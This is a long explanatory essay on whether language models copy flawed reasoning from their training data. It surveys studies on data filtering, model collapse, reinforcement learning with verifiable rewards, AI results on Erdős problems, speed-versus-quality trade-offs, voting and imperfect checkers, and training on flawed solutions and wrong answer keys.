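The tweet experiment by Xing and colleagues gives a rough measure of how much filtering can help. Replacing 80% of the short, popular posts with longer, less popular ones raised the model's science score by 14 points, and replacing the rest added less than one point. Even then, the model scored lower than it had originally, so the filtering prevented harm but did not add ability.

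Removing bugs from training data might help less than one would hope. Al-Kaswan and colleagues searched StarCoder2's training code and found that when it contained neither a bug nor its fix, the model still preferred the bug in more than 40% of cases.

A filter also has to recognise bad text. A model that has learned the same myth as the writers will not filter it out.

A different objection is that a model trained on the output of other models will get steadily worse, a problem researchers call model collapse.

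One cause is that rare material disappears. Suppose 1% of the texts on some subject contain a certain correct answer, and a model that has learned this proportion exactly writes 200 new texts. The chance that none of them contains the answer is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If none does, a model trained only on those 200 texts cannot recover the answer. As each new model trains on the previous one's output, more rare answers disappear.

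Low temperatures speed this up. At temperature 0.5, the popular wrong answer rose from 70% to 84% of a model's output. A second model that trains on this output and also runs at temperature 0.5 gives the wrong answer about 97% of the time. A right answer that starts in the majority gains in the same way. Training on model output therefore repeats the effect of averaging, which reduces independent errors and makes shared ones worse.

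Whether a model degrades depends on what happens to its output before the next round of training. If human text always makes up half of the training data, an answer found in 1% of human text will always make up at least 0.5% of the total. Checking the model's output can also improve the data. If a model solves a problem on 30% of its attempts, and a checker accepts every correct solution and 5% of the wrong ones, about 90% of the accepted solutions are correct. The next model then trains on much better work than the first one produced. If the checker accepts half of the wrong solutions, only about 46% of the accepted solutions are correct. The risk of degradation is greatest when unchecked model output replaces human text, and when each model learns only from the one before.

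*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open base model, with a version fine-tuned on chains of thought written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. The fine-tuned version solved clearly more problems at every number of attempts tested. This shows that model-written text can improve a model's reasoning, but it doesn't explain how DeepSeek-R1 became better than its own sources.

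### Rewarding answers that pass a check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is the most direct answer to the claim that models copy bad reasoning, because training no longer depends on what people wrote. If the model combines familiar steps in an order that appears in no document, and a reliable checker accepts the answer, training makes that combination more likely.

The model has to produce a solution at least once before training can reward it. If it succeeds on one attempt in 10,000 and training uses eight attempts per problem, the chance of at least one success is about 0.08%, so there will usually be nothing to reward.

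Yue and colleagues argue that this limit matters greatly in practice. They compared the pass@k of open models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

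A made-up example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a base model solves one problem on 20% of attempts and a harder one on 1%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first on 60% of attempts and the second never. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 10.5% to 30%. But with 256 attempts, the base model solves the first problem almost certainly and the second about 92% of the time, while the trained model still solves only the first. In a training run of their own, Yue and colleagues found that accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt, while pass@256 fell.

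They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model reach its existing solutions more often but doesn't give it new ones. Their further evidence was that the trained models solved almost no competition problems that their base models couldn't. The base models also assigned high probability to the trained models' solutions, although this check covered only two problems.

A model with hundreds of attempts at a mathematics problem can reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought for the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, the base model had at least one valid chain for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the base model had at least one valid chain for 5 of 6, after the group set aside one unclear case, and the trained model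 for 4 of 6. Luck does not seem to explain the result, though the competition sample is very small. The programming results support this too, because passing a full set of tests by guessing is almost impossible.

The case for reinforcement learning is stronger if "ability" means what a model can do in practice. Someone who asks a medical or legal question usually wants one good answer and has no automatic way to pick it from 256 attempts. A model that used to be right once in 100 attempts and is now right most of the time has become more useful, even if it could already produce the solution.

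Researchers also dispute how far the finding extends. Yue and colleagues tested mostly small models, and the training was modest by the standards of large companies. Increasing the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32 improved pass@k slightly, and they left open whether a model trained on a much larger scale would overtake its base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, in contrast, that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base model if the training follows a curriculum, meaning a planned order of problems.

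Training on easier problems first might help because it can give the model some successes on harder problems for training to reinforce. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate on a hard one from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts rises from 0.08% to 34%. Experiments are needed to show whether this happens often enough to matter, and the answer may differ between small open models and the largest commercial ones.

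Even if Yue and colleagues are right, their finding does not support the strong copying claim. They compared models trained with reinforcement learning to base models, and a base model is not limited to solutions found in its training text. A solution it produces once in 1,000 attempts may combine steps in a way that nobody has written down. Their result puts a limit on what reinforcement learning adds to pretraining, but it does not show how far a base model can go beyond its training text.

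### Problems without published solutions

A model can't have copied a solution that nobody has published. FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, comes close to meeting this condition because Epoch has not released the answers. The best score on its hardest part, Tier 4, was about 5% when that tier launched in July 2025. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

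These scores depend on final answers, so they don't establish that the reasoning was sound. The people who wrote the problems also knew how to solve them. And the test is not wholly independent of OpenAI, which now leads on it, because OpenAI funded its creation, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page.

Open problems are a harder test. Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician, left hundreds of them, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public list. Early claims that AI had solved some of these problems were unreliable. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), a vice president at OpenAI claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved ones. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports that an earlier OpenAI claim of this kind came from a literature search in which the model had found an existing solution. Tao, a mathematician,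 also warned that many Erdős problems had stayed open only because nobody had seriously tried them, and that people rarely report failures.

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, designed a test to avoid these problems. Bloom chose 68 open conjectures for their difficulty and interest, including only those whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Models had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. They had no internet access but could search an offline collection of mathematics papers. Each of five models got one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours.

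GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models solved none. Astra's total rose to five in further attempts with larger budgets. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000. Epoch completed another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures, and none succeeded. These runs were less systematic, and Adamczewski and Bloom do not count them towards the score.

One of the five, the oldest problem on the list, dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. Repeated doubling gives a set of n numbers whose largest member is 2ⁿ⁻¹. Mathematicians had already found sets with a somewhat smaller largest member, but Erdős conjectured that the largest member could never be less than some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, there is a set whose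 largest member is less than that fraction of 2ⁿ. It also refuted what Erdős and two co-authors had suspected about colouring certain infinite networks.

These two results are especially hard to explain as copying. Erdős held the best-known opinion about each problem, and he was wrong, so a model that only repeated expert opinion would have agreed with him.

For each proof, a program called Comparator confirmed that the model had proved the exact statement Epoch set, without adding assumptions, and ran the proof through Lean's kernel, the small part of the software that verifies the logic. People still had to check that the Lean statements matched the original problems. Most of the statements came from an existing public library, and Bloom reviewed the 18 that Epoch had translated automatically.

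No program can check whether the ideas were new. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often combine known techniques, and that experts may need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. In an earlier case, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, and other researchers took about a week to adapt its technique and disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

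By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the web page that tracks them, credits many of the solutions to a set of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. All the solutions appeared after June 2026, and no model Epoch had tested had a published knowledge cutoff later than that. The success rate behind OpenAI's proofs is harder to judge than the one in Epoch's tests, because OpenAI chose what to release, whereas Epoch fixed its problems and budget in advance.

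The most famous result came in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He published about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. A day later, the communities that maintain Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers had accepted it.

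Using several checkers helps for the same reason averaging does. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in different languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the certification covers only the classical hypothesis, while Alpöge also claims a more general version. No readable account of the argument exists yet. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge admitted the Lean code "is full of garbage obviously, but compiles", and that he thought the argument might turn out to be much simpler. He also said he had guided Claude towards the right approach. Unlike Epoch's runs, the proof therefore doesn't test what the model could have done alone, though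 Alpöge said Claude often "outpaced" him.

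## Why speed might cost quality, and why it might buy it

Lean checks a proof the same way no matter how quickly someone wrote it, so Claude's speed did not make Alpöge's result less reliable. Most work has no checker like that, so the claim that AI systems give up quality for speed is more plausible there.

A model that writes less before it answers does less computation on the problem and has fewer chances to detect a mistake. But speed might also improve quality, because a system that finishes in a tenth of the time can make ten attempts while a slower one makes one, and the user needs only one of the ten to be right. Whether speed helps or hurts a given system depends on what made it faster and on whether there is a way to tell its good attempts from its bad ones.

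### Speed that leaves the answers alone

Speculative decoding is a software technique that, like a better chip, can speed up a model without reducing output quality. A large model normally runs once for every token it writes, but it can check several proposed tokens in a single run. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them from left to right. The system keeps the drafted tokens before the first rejected one, replaces that one, discards the rest and starts a new draft.

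The method works because of the rule for accepting a token, which *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) gives as follows:

chance of accepting a token = min(1, p/d)

Here p is the probability that the large model gives the token, and d is the probability that the small one gives it. Suppose the large model would write "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%, while the small one drafts "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%. The large model accepts every "no", and accepts a "yes" with probability p/d, which is 0.6/0.8, or 75%. Accepted drafts therefore produce "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 20%. In the remaining 20% of cases, the large model rejects a "yes" and replaces it with a token that the small model proposed too rarely, which here is "no". The totals are 60% "yes" and 40% "no", the same as if the large model had worked alone.

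A poor draft model wastes time without lowering quality. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the usual speedup is two to three times. Some systems draw the replacement from the large model's ordinary probabilities. In the example, that would produce "yes" 72% of the time, so the small model would partly influence the answer.

Anthropic charges extra for this harmless kind of speed. According to *Fast mode*, a page of its developer guide, customers can get up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second from Claude Opus 5.5, using the same model with unchanged capabilities. This is the company's own claim, and the page does not explain the method. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported that when the mode launched for Opus 4.6, it cost up to six times the standard rate, or $150 per million output tokens for most requests. The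 price for Opus 5.5 is $40.

### Speed that can change them

The simplest way to save time is to use a smaller model. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested two open OpenAI models on 100 yes-or-no questions of fact. The 20-billion-parameter model was right 74.0% of the time and the 120-billion-parameter model 80.1%. But larger models are not always more accurate. On the same questions, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 beat the 235-billion-parameter version by 74.8% to 69.9%.

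Another way to speed up a model is to store its parameters less precisely, which is called quantization. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, a 4-bit number 16 and a 3-bit number only eight. Rounding the parameters reduces the data the chip has to move for each token. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) found that reasoning models lost no accuracy at some 8-bit and 4-bit settings, but that using fewer bits carried significant risks. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) measured one of the worst cases, in which rounding a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to 3 bits cut its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 17.5% to 4.5%. A 14-billion-parameter model lost only 4.0% on average across the tests.

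The rounded 1.5-billion-parameter model also wrote more, with its chain of thought growing from 19,100 tokens to 38,800. It would have to write each token in less than half the time to finish as quickly as before. The 2025 study did not find longer chains of thought, so the effect may depend on the model and on how severe the rounding is. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that small rounding errors can build up over a long chain of thought. That fits the finding in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) that the damage mostly affects hard problems with many steps. A developer who tests a rounded model only on general knowledge could therefore miss the damage.

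A system can also save time by thinking less. Anthropic has an effort setting that controls how many tokens Claude uses in a response. Anthropic describes this setting, unlike fast mode, as a trade-off between thoroughness and efficiency. Users can see and change the setting, but training that rewards short answers builds the same trade-off into the model. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a right answer and loses 0.1 points for every 1,000 tokens it uses. It solves a type of problem 80% of the time with 1,000 tokens and 95% of the time with 5,000. The short attempt scores 0.70 on average and the long one 0.45, so training favours the short one and gives up 15 percentage points of accuracy. With a penalty of 0.01, the long attempt would score higher. Xing and colleagues' experiment with tweets suggests that a model can learn to be too brief even when nobody intends it.

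Finally, a company can send some questions to a cheaper model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a program called a router chose between several models, which ranged from weaker and cheaper to stronger and more expensive, according to Fortune (2025). A router has to judge how hard a question is before any model has worked on it, and some hard questions look easy. DeepSeek-V3 failed to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK, a question that looks easy enough for the quickest model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman responds to GPT-5 backlash, outlines next steps* (2025), after GPT-5 users complained, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the router had made it perform significantly worse at times, though he gave no figure.

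OpenAI then let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes. It later removed the router for people on free accounts and the $5 subscription, so their questions went by default to GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series. The Decoder reported this, along with an "Answer now" button that cuts off a model's thinking. So a person who found ChatGPT quick and careless may have been using a weaker model than OpenAI's best, or one whose thinking had been cut short.

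### What several attempts can buy

Take a model that solves a certain problem on 30% of its attempts. If it makes five independent attempts and a perfect checker picks out any right answer, it fails only when all five are wrong:

1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83

So it succeeds 83% of the time, compared with 60% for a slower model that has time for only one attempt.

Now remove the checker and take a majority vote. Suppose that every wrong attempt gives the same wrong answer. The vote is right only if at least three of the five attempts are:

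10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.16

The model now succeeds 16% of the time, which is worse than with a single attempt. The table also includes the case where no two wrong attempts agree, with ties broken at random.

| Attempts | Perfect checker | Vote, all wrong answers different | Vote, one shared wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 54% | 16% |
| 25 | over 99% | over 99% | 2% |

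The model is equally good in all three columns. Voting removes only independent errors, and a popular misconception learned from the training data is the kind of error that attempts would share. Only something outside the model can catch such an error reliably, such as a test suite, a source document or a person who knows the subject. Asking the model to check its answer may not help, since it might make the same error again.

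### How often attempts share an error

In mathematics, wrong answers tend to differ from one another, which favours voting, where the most common of several answers is chosen. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed a public record of 256 attempts by a very small Llama model at each of 500 problems. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time, while the most common answer was right on 45% of the problems. The model was right in more than half of its attempts on only 20% of the problems, so most of the problems that voting got right were ones where right answers were a minority but the wrong answers disagreed with each other.

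But voting has limits. At least one of the 256 attempts was right on 88% of the problems, so on almost half of all the problems, the vote discarded a right answer the model had produced. Voting accuracy improved little after about 64 attempts, while the chance that at least one attempt was right kept rising.

Voting did much less in Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' experiment. They asked five open models yes-or-no questions on four subjects and collected 25 answers to each question from each model. Neither a majority vote nor any of four more elaborate methods, such as giving more weight to confident answers, improved accuracy consistently. On 35 very hard questions from a test called Humanity's Last Exam, the models were right only 10% to 28% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Voting lowered the larger OpenAI model's accuracy from 11.7% to 8.7%, though with so few questions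 that drop could be chance.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call yes-or-no questions the most favourable setting for voting, but in one respect they are the least favourable, because all the wrong votes go to the same answer instead of being split among several. Voting still helped one model, the smaller of the two from OpenAI. On the questions of fact, 25 votes raised its score from 74.0% to 79.9%, which matched the larger model's score with a single answer. The margin of error on the voted score was about eight points either way.

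The group also found shared errors where many wrong answers were possible. When several models got the same problem wrong on MATH, a set of competition problems, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. In another test, the researchers showed the models strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No choice was correct, but some pairs of models still agreed well above chance, scoring up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Models can therefore share a leaning without having copied any particular false statement, so overlapping training data may not fully explain their shared errors.

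Consulting different models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice questions to 15 models. A majority vote got 84.3% right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, though some agreement would happen by chance because multiple-choice questions have few wrong options. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that if independently trained models make different enough errors, their agreement can be a better guide than a model trained specially to grade reasoning steps.

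Running the same model several times may add almost nothing. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), Claude predicted people's votes in five separate runs. It gave the same prediction every time for over 99% of voters, and five runs were no more accurate than one for the groups it predicted worst.

Whether it is better to use a fixed amount of computation on many quick attempts or one long one also depends on how strongly the attempts' failures are correlated. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) compares the two in a simplified mathematical model. Many attempts did better at correlations of 0 and 0.2, while longer thinking did better at 0.5 and 0.8. These are calculations under stated assumptions, so they show that the correlation matters but not how high it is in real work.

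### Checkers that make mistakes

Few checkers are perfect. Suppose the model that is right 30% of the time uses a checker that passes every right answer but also 10% of wrong ones, and the model delivers the first answer that passes. With five attempts, it delivers a right answer 73% of the time, a wrong one 17% of the time, and no answer the remaining 10% of the time. With unlimited attempts, it always delivers an answer, but 19% of those answers are wrong. More attempts can't lower that figure, because every attempt carries the same risk of a wrong answer passing.

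In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write short programs until one passed the standard tests for the task, then ran the passing programs through a much larger set of hidden tests. Passing programs from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often, and many of those models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

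Stroebl and colleagues also gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each faulty one that passed the tests. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for making more attempts. If several attempts at a problem have all failed the tests, the problem is probably hard, and the next program to pass is more likely to be faulty. For some weak models, when the penalty was larger than the value of a correct program, the best number of attempts was zero. The models are old now, and the effect came largely from tasks with poor tests, so the finding is mainly about the tests.

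Checkers that look only at the final answer to a mathematics problem have a similar weakness, because they can accept right answers reached by faulty reasoning. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic marks with those given by people who read the solutions. Right answers with faulty reasoning were more common on harder tests, and the gap between automatic and human marks remained when models made more attempts.

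Reports and spreadsheets are harder to check than either. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 make ten attempts at each task in five collections of office and programming work, including banking, law and consulting. They then compared ways of choosing one attempt without an answer key. In every case, the model that had done the work also checked it. The table gives average scores over the five collections.

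| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Model reads the attempts and picks one | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| Model also checks them against the task's files | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| Same, with the VeriHarness procedure | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| Same, and the model corrects the chosen attempt | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Perfect choice among the ten | 62.7 | 63.1 |

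Voting gained less than a point for either model. Access to the files helped more, because a source document can contradict an error that all ten attempts share. The VeriHarness procedure roughly doubled the gain from file access. It has the model resolve disagreements between the attempts, then separately check where they agree for mistakes, using a human-written list of common failures. Opus 4.8 with this procedure gained only 4.1 of the 13.5 points that a perfect choice would have added.

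The records of Opus 4.8's attempts suggest that this is because the checker could use disagreements between them to decide where to look. On the banking, law and consulting tasks, 34% of the values that all ten attempts agreed on were wrong. Where the attempts disagreed, the right value was among them 74% of the time, but it was the most common one only 47% of the time. Choosing with the procedure beat the average attempt by 6.1 points on tasks where the ten attempts gave different answers, and by 0.6 points where they all gave the same answer.

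The checker never rejected a correct shared value, but it missed many wrong ones. In about 70% of those misses, it checked an earlier step, found it correct and stopped before the step with the error. Zhang, Han and colleagues later gave the model graders' marks on its practice tasks and let it rewrite its own list of common failures. In two separate runs, it added an instruction not to treat a recalculation that matches the ten attempts as confirmation.

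The user has to wait for this checking as well as for the attempts, so much of the time a fast model saves on each attempt goes into finding out which attempt to trust. The researchers intend the checking for work where quality matters more than a quick response.

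## What happens when models are trained on wrong solutions and wrong answers

If language models copied whatever reasoning their training data contained, a model trained on wrong solutions would reason wrongly. Researchers can test this by adding bad reasoning to the data and measuring the model's output. Xing and colleagues did something similar with tweets, but tweets contain little reasoning to copy. Other groups have used solutions that end in wrong answers, steps from a different problem, and answer keys with mistakes.

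### Fine-tuning on flawed solutions

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, fine-tuned small open models on three sets of solutions. People wrote and checked the first set. For the other two, the researchers had a larger model, Google's Gemma-2-27B-IT, attempt each problem 64 times. They put an attempt that reached the right answer in the second set, and in the third they put one that developers would normally throw away because its answer was wrong.

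The table gives the scores of Gemma-2-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, after training on each set. Countdown is a puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 2, 7 and 10. It has no human-written solutions.

| Test | Human-written | Model-written, wrong answers | Model-written, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 17% | 19% | 23% |
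| GSM8K (school problems) | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| Countdown (number puzzles) | – | 16% | 36% |

Training on wrong solutions beat training on human ones on all three tests that had both. This is weaker evidence against the copying claim than it seems, because the two sets differ in style as well as correctness. At the start of training on MATH, the model's loss was 0.86 on the human solutions and 0.58 on the wrong ones, so the wrong ones were much closer to what it would have written itself. The human solutions were also a weak baseline. Fine-tuning on them raised the MATH score to 17%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt did just as well.

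To test the effect of style, Chandra and colleagues had the larger Gemma model reword the human solutions without adding detail. This raised the 2-billion-parameter model's MATH score from 17% to 20%. A 9-billion-parameter version's score rose from 30% to 37%, its best result with any of the sets. The rewording made the text only slightly more predictable for the model, so it may have helped in some other way, perhaps by making the solutions clearer.

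The last two columns are a fairer test of whether correctness matters, because the same model wrote both sets of solutions. Training on wrong answers lowered scores by four points on MATH and three on MBPP. It didn't lower scores on GSM8K, but the larger model made so few mistakes on it that only 594 wrong solutions were available for training.

These losses are small partly because a solution with a wrong answer can still contain mostly good reasoning. Chandra and colleagues read ten of Gemma's solutions with wrong answers and ten with right answers. Six of those with wrong answers had only minor problems, while four of those with right answers were fundamentally flawed. In one problem, a student had to choose four courses out of six, including English and at least one of algebra and geometry. Gemma counted the three programmes that contain both algebra and geometry three times and missed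 the other six, but its total of 9 was still correct.

The group therefore had Gemma write solutions that were bad throughout, with made-up formulas and false lemmas. They mixed these with solutions that reached the right answer, in different proportions, and trained the 2-billion-parameter model on each mixture.

| Share of wholly flawed solutions | Score on MATH |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
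| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

The model in Chandra and colleagues' study scored 12% before fine-tuning, with no examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning on good solutions added eleven points, but making a quarter of the solutions flawed removed five of those. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the model tolerates moderate errors, because it still matched the 17% it scored after training on human-written solutions, but that is generous given the five-point loss. With 75% flawed solutions, training didn't improve the score, and with 100%, the score fell below where it started. The test has 500 problems, so each score has a margin of error of about three points, but the steady fall is hard to attribute to chance.

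The experiment shows that bad reasoning in the training data made the model less accurate. It measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the model repeated the made-up formulas.

The type of error also matters. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Alex Havrilla and Maia Iyer that distinguished local errors, such as a single miscalculation, from logical errors that corrupt every later step. Models could learn from data with a great many local errors, but even a few logical errors did serious damage.

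This may explain the Countdown results, where right answers mattered far more than on the other tests. Models trained on right solutions scored 34% to 38%, compared with 16% to 21% for models trained on wrong ones. A wrong solution to a competition problem may set up the right equation and make a mistake only in the last line. In Countdown, finding the exact combination is the whole task, so models can learn less from a failed attempt. They did learn something, since before training they scored 0%, or at most 16% with four examples in the prompt. The wrong solutions used for training all followed the rules of the puzzle.

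### Steps from the wrong problem

Two other groups trained models on problems with right answers but with steps taken from a different problem. Unlike flawed solutions, these steps weren't about the problem being solved, so they couldn't explain the answer.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models with half a billion parameters to solve mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. They trained the models from scratch, so nothing the models knew came from other text. Before giving a path, the models had to write out the steps of A\*, a standard search algorithm. For each square it reaches, A\* adds the distance travelled so far to an estimate of the distance left, and it always continues from the square with the lowest total. A program could check every step the models wrote, which isn't possible with the long, informal chains of thought that commercial models write.

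Models trained on swapped steps found paths about as well as models trained on correct steps, and did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Even the models trained on correct steps often wrote an invalid search and then a correct path. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths improved the paths but not the searches, which in some cases got worse.

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, got a different result in school-level mathematics. They used iGSM, a program that generates word problems along with the exact steps needed to solve them. A problem might give the number of manatees in each salt marsh and the number of organs of each type in a manatee, and the task is to find the number of organs in a marsh. The answers are whole numbers from 0 to 22, because the arithmetic goes back to 0 after 22. The group trained very small models, with 124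 million parameters, on problems that need up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer ones. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Steps in the training data | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| 10% scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| 30% scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| From another problem | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |

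The 81.7% for swapped steps is mostly due to easy problems. The model solved nearly all problems needing up to four operations, but only 30% of those needing eleven. On the longest problems, it did little better than a program that always answers 0, which would be right about 15% of the time.

Apparently the model could solve short problems without help from the steps it wrote, but needed useful steps for long ones. It is unclear why swapped steps did so much less harm in the mazes. It may be because the answer to a maze is a long list of moves, so the model can do part of the work as it writes each one. The answer to a word problem is a single number, so without useful steps the model has to work it out all at once.

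These results make it risky to treat a chain of thought as a record of how the model reached its answer. The model trained with 10% scrambling answered as well as one trained on clean steps, but none of its solutions passed the checks. Even the model trained on correct steps gave invalid steps for 31.6% of its right answers on the hardest problems. More than half of those solutions had correct form and arithmetic but used the wrong quantities, which a reader could easily miss.

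Puduppully and colleagues conclude only that a model that writes an invalid chain of thought may still have done useful reasoning internally. They do not claim that chains of thought are useless, and their results on long problems suggest the opposite.

These results partly support the claim that models copy bad reasoning. Models trained on swapped steps wrote steps for other problems, and models trained on solutions with unnecessary calculations wrote unnecessary calculations too. But they often gave the right answer anyway, so a model can copy bad steps without copying a bad conclusion. However, both studies used small models that learned a single task. A large model has seen millions of explanations that do match their problems, and its answers may depend more on the steps it writes.

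### How a wrong answer key affects training

Reinforcement learning takes only the problems and the answer key from the training data. Its most common method, GRPO, gives an attempt a reward of 1 if the answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. It then compares the attempt with the rest of its group, meaning the model's other attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

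Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Suppose the answer to a problem is 15. In 16 attempts, the model answers 12 eight times, 15 four times and something else four times. With a correct answer key, the attempts that answered 15 get an advantage of about +1.7 and the rest get about −0.6. If the key wrongly lists 12, the attempts that answered 12 get +1 and the rest, including the four correct ones, get −1. Training then reinforces the model's most common mistake and makes the correct answer less likely.

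If the model never reaches the answer in the key, every attempt fails and the model learns nothing from the problem. A wrong key therefore does the most harm when it contains a mistake the model already makes.

### The dispute over wrong labels

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported a result in *Spurious Rewards* that seemed to contradict this. They found the most common answer that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model that specialises in mathematics, gave to each training problem. They kept only the problems where that answer was wrong and used the wrong answers as the answer key, which should be the worst kind of key by the reasoning above.

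The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 24.1 points from 49.4%. It rose by 29.1 points with the correct answer key, by 21.4 points with random rewards that ignored the answer, and by 13.8 points when the model was rewarded just for putting its answer in a box, as instructed.

A model can't learn mathematics from random rewards, so the training must have brought out something it could already do. Shao and colleagues found that one such ability was reasoning in code. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code. Those solutions were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the ones in plain language. During training, the share with code rose to about 90% or more, even when the rewards were wrong or random. Simply making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by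 15 points.

The group suggested two reasons why wrong labels (incorrect answers in the answer key) might help. Many of these labels were close to the right answer, so training rewarded mostly correct reasoning. The model also had to finish its solution and state an answer clearly to earn any reward, so wrong labels may have worked much like the reward for putting the answer in a box.

The gains mostly disappeared with other families of models. Llama and OLMo models improved little with wrong or random rewards, and some got worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and also found that these rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not Llama. It attributes the difference to contamination, meaning that Qwen had probably seen the test problems in pretraining. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, report that when shown the first 60% of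 each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, and a Llama model 3.8%. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), Qwen's developers have acknowledged possible contamination from MATH.

Shao and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, correct labels had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. When they revised the paper in February 2026, they left the wrong-label figure out of the abstract and warned there that large gains can come from random rewards that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

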